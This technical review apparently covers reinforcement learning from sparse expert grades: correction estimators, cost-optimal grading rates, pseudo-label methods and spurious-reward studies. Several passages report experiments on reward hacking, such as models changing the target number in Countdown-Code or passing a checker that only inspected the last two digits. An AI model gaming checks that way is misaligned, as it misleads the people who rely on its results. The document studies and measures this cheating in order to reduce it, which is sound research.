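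This holds only if the reward model wasn't trained on the grade that corrects it. In the six-step loop described earlier, the reward model trains on each round's grades before it scores that round's answers. If it fits the 4 exactly, then *r* − *f* is zero for the graded answer, so there is no correction and the other nine answers can stay at 7. The developer can avoid this by scoring the answers with the previous round's reward model, computing the corrections, and only then training on the new grades. The developer can also split the grades into parts and compute the corrections from each part using a reward model trained on the other parts.

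Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the grading probabilities or the predictions are right. If physicians skip long answers more often than the developer assumes, *p* is wrong for those answers, but the correction still averages zero if the predictions for them are right on average. When a computer draws the sample and the physicians grade all of it, the developer knows *p* exactly and doesn't need the predictions to be right. A closely related method, prediction-powered inference, combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and lists many studies that use it to evaluate AI systems, with a judge model's scores as the predictions and human feedback as the labels. Most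 of these studies assume that the sampling doesn't depend on earlier results, which is true of purely random grading.

### How much the predictions help

Let σ² be the variance of expert grades between responses and *s*² the mean squared prediction error, the average of (*r* − *f*)². For any one response, *m*/*p* has a variance of (1−*p*)/*p*, as in the calculation for hidden returns, so the correction adds (1−*p*)/*p* times (*r* − *f*)². The average corrected grade over *N* independent responses then has the variance

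$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\,s^2\right]$$

With *p* = 0.1 and *s*² = 0.2σ², this variance is 2.8σ²/*N*. Averaging only the graded responses gives σ²/(*pN*), or 10σ²/*N*. Grading 10% of the responses and using the predictions is therefore about as precise as grading 36% without them.

An *s*² of 0.2σ² is hard to achieve, though. A reward model with no systematic error needs a correlation of about 0.89 with the expert's grades, and disagreement between experts can make that impossible. If half the variance in grades comes from differences between physicians, even a reward model that perfectly predicts the average physician's grade has an *s*² of 0.5σ².

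Writing *F* for the number of grades, *pN*, gives the same variance in a more revealing form:

$$\frac{\sigma^2-s^2}{N}+\frac{s^2}{F}$$

More ungraded responses reduce only the first term. In the medical case, with *s*² = 0.2σ², the 2,000 grades and 98,000 predictions together give an estimate as precise as one from about 9,300 grades. Adding more ungraded responses can never make it more precise than an estimate from 10,000 grades.

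If the reward model predicts the same average grade for everything, *s*² equals σ² and the first term disappears. Ungraded responses then contribute nothing. If its predictions are worse than that constant, *s*² exceeds σ² and the ungraded responses do harm. A developer can guard against this by giving the predictions a weight β:

$$\bar r_{\text{graded}}+\beta\,\big(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{graded}}\big)$$

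Bars denote averages. When the number of grades is exactly *pN*, β = 1 gives the earlier corrected average, and β = 0 ignores the predictions. *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime* (2025) applies this formula to training gradients, replacing *f* with an approximation of the gradient that takes little compute. The estimate is unbiased for any predictor and any fixed β, and the best β shrinks towards zero as the predictions get worse. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, tunes a similar weight.

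### The best rate for a given cost

Suppose writing a response costs *c* and grading one costs *k*. The total is *N*(*c* + *pk*). Multiplying it by the variance removes *N* and gives a measure of the cost of a given precision:

$$\left[\sigma^2-s^2+\frac{s^2}{p}\right](c+pk)$$

Only two parts of this product depend on *p*. The part (σ² − *s*²)*kp* rises with the grading rate, and *s*²*c*/*p* falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best rate:

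$$p^*=\sqrt{\frac{s^2\,c}{(\sigma^2-s^2)\,k}}$$

With *s*² = 0.2σ², the best grading rate is 5% if a grade costs 100 times as much as a response, and 1.6% if it costs 1,000 times as much, the ratio in Christiano's cost score. The best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of this ratio, so making grades 100 times as expensive cuts the rate to a tenth of what it was.

The next table uses the ratio of 1,000. Each entry is the cost of reaching a given precision, as a percentage of the cost when experts grade every response.

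| Grading rate | *s*² = 0.05σ² | *s*² = 0.2σ² | *s*² = 0.5σ² | *s*² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 7 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
| 1% | 7 | 23 | 55 | 110 |
| 2% | 7 | 23 | 53 | 105 |
| 5% | 10 | 24 | 53 | 102 |
| 10% | 15 | 28 | 55 | 101 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best rate | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 100% |

The exact rate matters little. With *s*² = 0.2σ², any rate from 0.5% to 5% costs at most 8% more than the best one, and the physicians' 2% is almost ideal. The accuracy of the reward model matters far more, since lowering *s*² from 0.5σ² to 0.05σ² cuts the cost at a 2% rate to about a seventh. A low rate also requires more responses for the same precision. With *s*² = 0.2σ² and a 2% rate, the model has to write 10,800 answers, of which physicians grade 216, to match the precision of 1,000 answers that are all graded.

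When the predictions explain none of the variation in grades, the best grading rate is 100%, because every ungraded response is wasted. But this waste adds little to the total cost when a response costs a thousandth as much as a grade. At a 2% rate, the developer pays for the same number of grades and 50 times as many responses, which raises the total by only about 5%. Good results at a 2% rate therefore don't prove that the model learned anything from the ungraded responses.

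*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit of combining a cheap rater with an expensive one depends on the cheap rater's error, how unevenly the errors are spread, and the variance of the expensive ratings. Uneven errors help if the developer can tell which answers are likely to have large ones. Suppose *s*² is 1.1σ² for a recognisable tenth of the answers and 0.1σ² for the rest, which averages 0.2σ². Grading 5.4% of the first kind and 1.6% of the second keeps the overall rate at 2% and lowers the variance from 10.8σ²/*N* to 8.4σ²/*N*. Each correction then has to use the grading probability for that kind of answer.

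### From an average grade to a gradient

These formulas describe how precisely a developer can estimate the policy's average grade. Training needs a gradient, and the corrected grade can take the place of the reward in REINFORCE:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde r_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The average update is still the one that full grading would give, as long as the baseline *b* depends neither on the response nor on whether an expert graded it. In *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for systems that choose from a fixed set of actions, such as which product to recommend. Their method learns from old records in which most purchases or ratings are missing but clicks and viewing times are always visible. It predicts the missing reward from the visible signals and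 corrects the prediction wherever the real reward is known. Discarding the incomplete records is also unbiased but much noisier. Their method reduces the variance by an amount proportional to (1−*p*)/*p* times the reduction in squared prediction error, which matches the formula for the average grade. It beat existing methods on synthetic and real data, though they did not train language models.

The best grading rate for estimating an average isn't necessarily the best for training. In the training gradient's variance, each squared prediction error is weighted by the squared length of that response's gradient, ∇log π, so an error of the same size adds more noise when that gradient is longer. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) also shows that a learned value function minimises the noise in each action's own part of the gradient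 but not in the whole gradient, because actions share the network's parameters.

Using the variance σ² can also make a reward model look more useful than it is. Suppose grades have a variance of 0.25, with 0.05 due to differences in difficulty between prompts and 0.20 due to differences between answers to the same prompt. A reward model that predicts how difficult each prompt is, but not which answers are better, has an *s*² of 0.20, or 0.8σ². In the formula for the best rate, this counts as explaining a fifth of the variance, but a good baseline for each prompt already removes that fifth. For training, the developer should measure how well the model predicts differences between answers to the same prompt.

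Rare, very large corrections cause a problem when training software limits extreme values. In the example with ten answers, if the baseline is 6, each ungraded answer has an advantage of +1 and the graded one has −29. The average over all ten is the correct −2. If the software limits advantages to the range from −5 to +5, the average becomes +0.4, and training reinforces an answer that it should discourage. At a 2% grading rate, the graded answer's advantage would be −149 before clipping. Many training programs instead limit the size of the whole gradient, which also shrinks batches with large corrections more than others. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that PPO's own form of clipping accepts bias in exchange for robustness.

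GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does something similar. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this division on tasks where an automatic check accepts some responses that cheat. A more reliable program, standing in for the expert, checks a sample of the accepted responses. In one task, Countdown-Code, the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers, and it can cheat by changing the target. An accepted response earns 1.2, an ordinary failure earns 0.2, and a known cheat should earn −0.8. The 2-point difference between an accepted response and a known cheat is divided by the checking rate, so at a rate of 28% a caught cheat gets 1.2 − 2/0.28, or −5.94.

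If a group has four cheats and four failures and one cheat is caught in the sample, the division gives the caught cheat an advantage of −2.42, each uncaught cheat +0.59 and each failure +0.17. No advantage in a group of eight can go below −2.47, however large the correction, so the formula removes most of the penalty and still rewards the three uncaught cheats. Averaged over all possible samples, the cheats in this group get a slightly positive total advantage, whereas checking every response would give them a strongly negative one. When Li and colleagues trained with the division, 19% of responses in the last ten steps still cheated, compared with under 1% without it.

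A developer can simply leave out the division, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) does. Li and colleagues also tested a correction that Sakib and colleagues had proposed, which keeps it:

$$\hat A_i = A_i^{f}+\frac{z}{q}\,\big(A_i^{r}-A_i^{f}\big)$$

Here the advantages $A_i^{f}$ and $A_i^{r}$ are computed from the predictions for the whole group and from the real grades, respectively. *z* is 1 if the experts graded the group, which happens with probability *q*. The result is unbiased because the division comes before the correction. The drawback is that experts have to grade whole groups.

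### Corrections in language-model training

Several methods bring these ideas closer to language models. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fits a reward model to the labelled part of the data, then corrects it using its errors on the labelled data. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies doubly robust estimation to alignment, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a semi-supervised problem. The experiments most relevant to the grading rate are on reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy a flawed check without doing the task.

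In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) gave reliable labels to a random sample of responses and varied the share sampled. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The ordinary check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then audited each accepted response for full correctness with a fixed probability. They used these audits to estimate which changes to the model would make cheating more likely, and adjusted training to counter them. The share of correct responses was 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

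Using a quarter of the labels worked nearly as well as using all of them, but the task had one obvious way to cheat, which a modest number of audits would expose. The labels came from a known rule rather than from experts, and 25% was the lowest rate tested. The correction also acts on the gradient of the cheating probability, so the experiment doesn't directly test the corrected grade.

Their results also show how much *s*² can change during training. If the check's output is the prediction, *s*² is the share of responses that it wrongly accepts. By the end of the uncorrected run that share was 0.97, while the variance of true correctness was 0.02, so a constant would have been a far better prediction. A medical reward model would probably deteriorate less, but the developer should keep measuring *s*² on fresh grades. If it rises from 0.2σ² to 0.5σ², the best rate at a cost ratio of 1,000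 goes from 1.6% to 3.2%. Staying at 1.6% would add less than 2% to the cost of reaching a given precision, but with the same number of responses the variance would be 2.4 times what it was before *s*² rose. The developer therefore mainly needs more grades, from either a higher rate or a longer run.

Li and colleagues' training runs show why the factor 1/*p* is necessary. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, starting when it cheated in about a quarter of its responses. In one condition, they checked random groups, covering about a third of the accepted responses, and gave each cheat they caught a fixed penalty without the factor. Across three runs, the model cheated in 36% to 52% of its responses in the last ten steps. With the same penalty and checking rate, the group correction, which includes the factor 1/*q*, brought cheating below 2% in two runs and to 3.4% in the third.

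The results on Countdown-Code were less favourable. Correcting single responses and correcting whole groups both nearly eliminated cheating, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a biased, less noisy method. That method checks the groups with the fewest accepted responses first and gives detected cheating a fixed penalty. Training with every accepted response checked came within about two points of the biased method. Since the group correction has the same average update as full checking, its shortfall must come from the randomness of the corrections or from which groups were checked. In one run, checking groups with few accepted responses more often, and adjusting the weights to match, recovered 6.8 points.

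The comparison changed at lower rates. When 10% of accepted responses to the programming problems were checked, the biased method left cheating in 40% to 45% of responses, while the group correction reduced it to 0.8% in its single run. The less noisy method needed a rate of about 20% to work on these problems. Li and colleagues treated their strong check as error-free, and every run lasted only 40 steps. Physicians' grades would be noisier, and each correction would have five times as much weight at a rate of 2% as at 10%.

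## Language-model experiments with labels for part of the data

Since late 2025, researchers have trained language models on mathematics problems while hiding the correct answers to most of them. As in the medical case, each response earns a single reward, and only part of the data has labels. Here a label is a reference answer to a problem, not a grade for one response. When a problem has no reference answer, the training system can use a pseudo-label, usually the answer that most of the model's responses agree on.

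### What unlabelled problems add

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on randomly drawn problems. The model wrote eight responses to each problem on every pass through the data. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| 1,000 labelled problems | 39.4 |
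| The same, plus 3,000 unlabelled ones with majority votes | 39.2 |
| The same, plus 3,000 unlabelled ones rewarded for confidence | 40.0 at best |
| The same, plus 3,000 unlabelled ones chosen by TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled problems | 43.1 |

Simply mixing in the unlabelled problems added at most 0.6 points, and nothing with majority votes. The paper's own method, TraPO, added 3.2 points with the same 1,000 labels. It came within half a point of training with all 4,000 problems labelled.

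TraPO also uses majority votes but tries to keep only the reliable ones. After each pass, it records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of responses that match the reference answer, and for an unlabelled one, the share that match the majority answer. The pass rates so far form a list *T*, which TraPO compares with the average list $\bar T$ for the labelled problems:

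$$\text{similarity} = \frac{T\cdot\bar T}{\lVert T\rVert\,\lVert\bar T\rVert}$$

If labelled problems went from 25% to 50% to 75% on average, an unlabelled problem with the same history has a similarity of 1, and one that went from 75% to 50% to 25% has a similarity of 0.71. The model trains only on labelled problems for the first several passes. TraPO then adds the 10% of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity, plus any others above a fixed threshold. The reasoning is that a problem the model is really learning to solve should improve in the same way as the labelled ones.

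The model's score depended heavily on the threshold. It scored 42.6 at a threshold of 0.5, but 39.4 at 0.1 and 39.6 at 0.7, about the same as with the labelled problems alone. A developer who relies on physicians' grades would have to use some of them to find a good threshold.

Yang and colleagues also tested leaving whole subjects unlabelled, the case that Finn and colleagues studied in robots. They combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields. Training on the labelled problems alone gave scores of 39.4 on mathematics and 52.1 on three tests outside it. Adding the unlabelled problems with unfiltered majority votes lowered the scores to 35.2 and 45.8. With TraPO, the scores were 41.0 and 56.9, close to the 41.9 and 57.8 from labelling all 2,000 problems. The filter therefore helped even when none of the labelled problems came from the same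 fields as the unlabelled ones.

The best-known result from this work is that TraPO scored 45.6 on mathematics after training on 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, compared with 45.5 for training on 45,000 labelled problems. Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that TraPO won on all benchmarks, but the fully labelled run did better on two of the six mathematics tests and tied on a third. Three repeats of the smaller experiment averaged 42.8, with a spread of ±0.4, so the 0.1-point gap on mathematics is best treated as a tie. TraPO led by 2.4 points on the tests outside mathematics. The 45.5 comes from an earlier paper by Yan and colleagues, so the comparison is less tightly controlled.

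A tie with about an eleventh of the labels is still a good result, but training on 4,000 labelled problems alone already gave 43.1, and the other 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points. One likely reason, which Yang and colleagues point to, is that many passes over a small set can be better than a few passes over a large one. In their timings, fully labelled training on the same eight processors took about 25 hours for 4,000 problems and 57 hours for 45,000, so each problem in the small set got roughly five times as much computing time.

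### Varying the rate and the number of labels separately

In the control experiments, a higher observation rate usually came with more labels, so the effects of the two couldn't be separated. Yang and colleagues varied both the number of problems and the share of problems with labels. The last column shows results from ordinary training with every problem labelled, where they reported them.

| Problems in training | 12.5% labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled | 100% labelled |
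|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.1 | 39.4 |
| 2,000 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 41.5 | |
| 4,000 | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.8 | 43.1 |
| 16,000 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 45.9 | |

Each row keeps the number of problems fixed. With 16,000 problems, cutting the labeled share from 50% to 12.5% removed three quarters of the labels and lowered the score by 1.8 points. With 4,000 problems, the same cut lowered it by 2.1 points. With 1,000 problems, the score did not drop, and scores varied by more than a point without any pattern. Most of these scores probably come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

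When two runs in the table had the same number of labels, the one with the lower label rate always scored higher, because it had more unlabelled problems to train on. With 1,000 labels, the model scored 39.4 when it trained on 1,000 problems, 41.5 on 2,000 and 42.6 on 4,000. With 500 labels, the scores were 39.1, 41.0 and 41.7. Scores at a label rate of 12.5% ranged from 39.7 to 44.1, so the rate alone is a poor predictor of the score.

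This grid is the clearest evidence here that a low labelling rate does no harm by itself when the number of labels stays the same. It doesn't show that unlabelled answers would be equally useful in medicine. The extra problems helped because TraPO could derive fairly reliable rewards for them from agreement between short final answers. If the number of passes over the data was the same, the larger sets also gave the model more updates.

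The labels may contribute less than they appear to in the table, because some gains in these experiments don't require correct rewards. The same model scored 38.3 after training on 45,000 problems without labels, only 1.1 points below its score with 1,000 labels.

### When the model's votes replace the missing labels

Training on a majority vote tends to strengthen whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose the model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. In a group of eight responses, the wrong answer wins the vote about 71% of the time, if ties are split evenly. Training then makes that answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote. If the percentages were reversed, the same process would strengthen the correct answer. A model can therefore improve at first and still repeat its mistakes more and more consistently.

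Wang and colleagues observed this in Qwen3 models trained only on majority votes. Scores rose and then fell sharply, and the share of correct votes was already declining before scores fell. Training became stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong votes, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

One of their examples shows how a vote can reward wrong responses and penalize the correct one. The correct answer to a problem about lost games was 6. Of the eight responses, two gave 3, two gave 4, one gave 10, one gave 6, and two gave no usable answer. The vote went to 3, so under GRPO both responses with a 3 got an advantage of +1.73 and the correct response got −0.58. With the reference answer, the correct response would have got +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

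Wang and colleagues measure the damage by the distance *d* between the two lists of advantages, which is 4.41 here. In the simplest case, where the gradients of the *G* responses are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between the correct update and the one based on the vote is

$$\cos\theta = 1-\frac{d^2}{2G}$$

For this example it is −0.22, so the update from the vote points partly in the opposite direction from the correct one.

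Their main experiments tested whether a limited number of labels prevents the collapse. The training set had 17,398 mathematics problems, and the training system could request reference answers for 20% of them during training. In the random condition, it chose the labelled problems at random and used majority votes for the rest. CARE is the researchers' own method. They also trained models on logic puzzles about working out who is lying.

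| Model and task | Before training | Votes only | 20% random labels plus votes | 20% labels with CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, mathematics | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion, mathematics | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| 4 billion, logic | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| 8 billion, logic | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

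On mathematics, models trained on votes for four fifths of the problems and random labels for the other fifth. The labels made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. On the logic puzzles, the largest model ended up worse than before training, despite having thousands of correctly graded responses.

When Wang and colleagues discarded the unlabelled problems and trained on the randomly chosen 20% alone, the models did better than with the votes included. The random labels were useful, but the votes on the remaining problems cancelled out the benefit, so the result with votes doesn't show that a 20% rate is too low or that random selection doesn't work. In this case, ignoring unlabelled episodes, the simple baseline from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked better than including them with the votes.

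A preliminary experiment supports the same point more strongly. In its random condition, the researchers labeled a random sample of the problems on which the vote was wrong, so every label corrected a mistake. Training still collapsed because enough wrong votes remained. Training was much more stable when they labeled the problems with the largest *d*, but finding those problems requires knowing the true answers in advance.

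CARE trains two small networks on the labels collected so far, one to predict which votes are correct and the other to predict how large *d* is for the rest. For the two larger models on mathematics, CARE used the votes on the 25% of problems where they seemed most reliable, requested labels for 20%, and dropped the other 55%. Its good results combine filtered votes with requested labels, so they don't measure how well labels for randomly chosen problems would work. In separate experiments with the smallest model, CARE matched fully labelled training once it had labels for 40% of the problems.

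A developer who works with physicians can't use majority votes in this form, because no two long medical answers are identical. A reward model would usually estimate the missing grades instead. Its errors can also grow during training, as in the earlier experiments on reward-model drift, but it learns from the experts' grades, while a vote measures only how often the model's own answers agree.

### Whether 10% of the labels can beat all of them

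Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, make the strongest claim for a low label rate. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on hard mathematics problems, and their method scored higher with 10% of the labels than ordinary training did with all of them.

GeoMin judges votes by the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In the first stage, the model trains only on labelled problems, and GeoMin records the typical direction of the activations at the end of correct and wrong responses. These directions gradually move apart. In the second stage, it checks whether the responses that won a vote look like the correct ones and whether the losing responses look like the wrong ones:

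$$s=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\sigma_k\left(\rho_k^{\text{correct}}-\rho_k^{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

Here ρ measures how well response *k* fits each group, summed over the most informative layers of the network, and σ is +1 for responses in the majority and −1 for the others. Problems with a high *s* join the training data. In this experiment, GeoMin found 88.5% of the reliable votes, compared with 12.3% for TraPO, and about nine in ten of the votes GeoMin selected were correct.

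| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Majority votes, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| 10% labels plus unfiltered votes | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| 10% labels plus TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| 10% labels, GeoMin without its second stage | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| 10% labels, full GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All labels, ordinary training | 46.7 | 70.0 |

The claim holds for the average mathematics score, where GeoMin leads by 1.2 points. It won on four of the six mathematics tests. On the three tests outside mathematics, it averaged half a point lower and won on only one. Zhu and colleagues do not report how much these averages vary across repeated runs. The 1.2-point lead is larger than the ±0.4 spread found for TraPO, but that figure comes from a different model and dataset.

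The compared runs also differ in more than the number of labels. In its first stage, GeoMin triples the advantages on problems where correct and wrong responses still have similar representations inside the network. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with the "indiscriminate fitting" of full supervision, so the fully labelled run apparently didn't have the extra weighting. Training with that weighting on 10% of the labels, without any unlabelled problems, scored 46.2 on mathematics, half a point below the fully labelled run. A fairer test of the effect of the missing labels would apply the same weighting with every label available.

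GeoMin's second stage, which adds the unlabelled problems, improved the score by 1.7 points on mathematics and 2.5 points outside it. These gains are the better estimate of what unlabelled data contributed, and both are smaller than the 3.2 points TraPO gained in its own paper. TraPO did much less well in GeoMin's experiments, beating unfiltered votes by only 0.6 points on mathematics and falling behind them elsewhere. The benefit of a filter therefore depends on the model and the data.

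Zhu and colleagues also varied the label rate. With 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, GeoMin scored 44.2, 46.9, 47.9 and 48.4 on mathematics. Going from 1% to 5% added 2.7 points, while going from 10% to 20% added only 0.5. The total number of problems stayed the same, so these differences combine the effects of a higher label rate and more labels.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, puts TraPO, GeoMin and several related methods into one software framework. The team reports that one configuration beat a fully labelled reference using 10% of the labels, and another beat it using 57.9% of the training data and labels for 29.3%. In a business application with a fixed budget of 500 labels, filtered pseudo-labels improved a measure of credit assignment by up to 14 points. For medical empathy, filtering out 28% of the training examples gave a result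 within 1.9 points of training on everything. This experiment reduced the amount of training data, so it doesn't test a lower grading rate. The results extend the approach beyond public benchmarks, but they are not an independent replication because so many of the same people were involved.

### One reference answer is worth many grades

The percentages in these experiments are percentages of problems that have reference answers, while the physicians' 2% is a percentage of individual responses. One reference answer is enough to grade all eight responses in a group, and it can be reused for the eight new responses on the next pass.

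The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how large the difference is. Two passes through 17,398 problems with eight responses each produce about 278,000 responses. With a 20% budget, the training system can make about 6,960 requests for a reference answer, and each one grades eight responses:

$$2\times 17{,}398\times 0.2\times 8 \approx 55{,}700$$

About 3,480 reference answers are enough for all 55,700 grades if the second pass uses the same labeled problems as the first, and about 6,960 if it uses different ones. Physicians who grade single responses would have to read all 55,700, which is 28 times their budget of 2,000. At five minutes per response, that would take about 4,600 hours instead of 167.

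The gap is even wider for TraPO, because its model went through the labelled problems more often. Yang and colleagues give the warm-up as five passes in one place and eight in another. With 1,000 labelled problems and eight responses to each, comparison with the reference answers had produced between 40,000 and 64,000 grades before any unlabelled problem entered training. Even the smallest run in their grid, with 125 labelled problems, would generate 1,000 grades per pass and reach the physicians' total after two passes.

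The physicians' 2,000 grades would cover 250 groups of eight answers, once each. The developer could spread them over more prompts, but the model would still get far less feedback than from 2,000 labels in the mathematics experiments. Two physicians may also grade the same answer differently, whereas the mathematics labels contain little disagreement.

Reference answers, like the criteria physicians write for HealthBench, are prepared only once per question, so the mathematics results are a better guide to training with expert-written criteria than to training with grades for sampled answers. However, a judge model can misapply criteria in ways that a program comparing two numbers can't.

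### Ratings and reactions from people

Older evidence from machine translation uses real human judgements of whole outputs. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected five-point ratings and pairwise preferences for translations. They trained a reward model on ratings of 800 translations and used its predictions to train the translation system. The system improved by more than one point on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation.

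This translation experiment is similar in form to the medical case, since people judged only 800 complete outputs, fewer than the physicians' 2,000, and a reward model supplied the other rewards. But the system could already translate, the gain was modest, and a source text constrains its translation much more than a medical question constrains its answer.

Even a large number of ratings may not improve a model if the ratings are unreliable. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues tried to improve a translation system with feedback from eBay customers. The customers' five-star ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, but feedback inferred from what customers did in a search task did improve the system. Physicians should be more careful raters than shoppers, but a developer still needs to check how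 consistent the physicians' grades are before deciding how many to buy.

Researchers at Meta used a much larger stream of sparse feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of a deployed language model could respond to an answer with a heart, but most answers got no reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, then trained the language model using those predictions as a reward, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts became 28% more common. The model could also exploit the heart reward, so the researchers had to balance it against the other objectives.

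The Meta experiment shows that training can work when most responses have no human signal, but its reactions are not a random sample because users decide whether to react. An answer without a heart may be bad, or the user may have moved on. Having physicians grade a random sample of responses avoids that ambiguity. The main results of all three human-feedback studies come from a fixed amount of feedback, so they don't show how performance changes with the grading rate. Only the experiments with reference answers varied the share of labelled data, and in those experiments one label could grade dozens of responses.

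## How pretraining can make a low grading rate look sufficient

Most control agents start from random weights, so they have to learn everything they end up doing well. A language model is pretrained on a large share of the web before anyone grades its answers, so it may already have most of the skill the developer wants. Fewer grades may then be enough, because they only have to bring out that skill. But the score may also rise for reasons unrelated to the grades, which makes a low grading rate look sufficient even if the grades had almost no effect.

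*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a skill of this kind. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the open model that Yang and colleagues trained with TraPO, writes Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, a common mathematics test. It cannot run the code, so it has to guess the output, but 60.9% of its answers with code are correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. If an expert graded 25 random answers of each kind, the expected gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, so 50 grades would usually be enough to show which kind is more often correct. Part of the gap may exist because the model uses code on easier problems, but making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. Teaching a model mathematics that it cannot do at all would take far more than 50 grades.

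### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues trained this model with GRPO on one set of problems and changed only the reward rule, except in the run with a single problem.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one problem used throughout | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
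| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% as much gain as correct rewards. When the researchers varied the probability of a reward, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%, and didn't change at zero. The 0.1% run is equivalent to giving top marks to one random response in a thousand and recording every missing grade as 0. Someone who saw only the final score might conclude that a grading rate of 0.1% is enough.

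The effect depended on the model and the test. Rewards unrelated to correctness almost never improved Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

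### Competing explanations

With random rewards the advantages average zero, so a plain policy gradient shouldn't favour any behaviour. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit on updates that GRPO takes from PPO. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and stops pushing it down once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Averaged over random advantages, the remaining push on the token is

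$$\begin{cases}\text{up} & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ \text{none} & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ \text{down} & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, illustrate this with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 is pushed back whenever its probability leaves the range from 0.4 to 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token is only pushed up. Behaviour that was already likely therefore becomes more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

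Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. When they trained the same model on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had also trained without clipping and found that accuracy in individual runs rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues also used random rewards without clipping on a Llama model that had already been trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when training became unstable.

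They suggest that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. If *n* of *G* responses are correct, the expected loss of advantage for the correct ones is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, this loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given those responses. The formula can therefore explain why a strong model loses less, but not why it improves.

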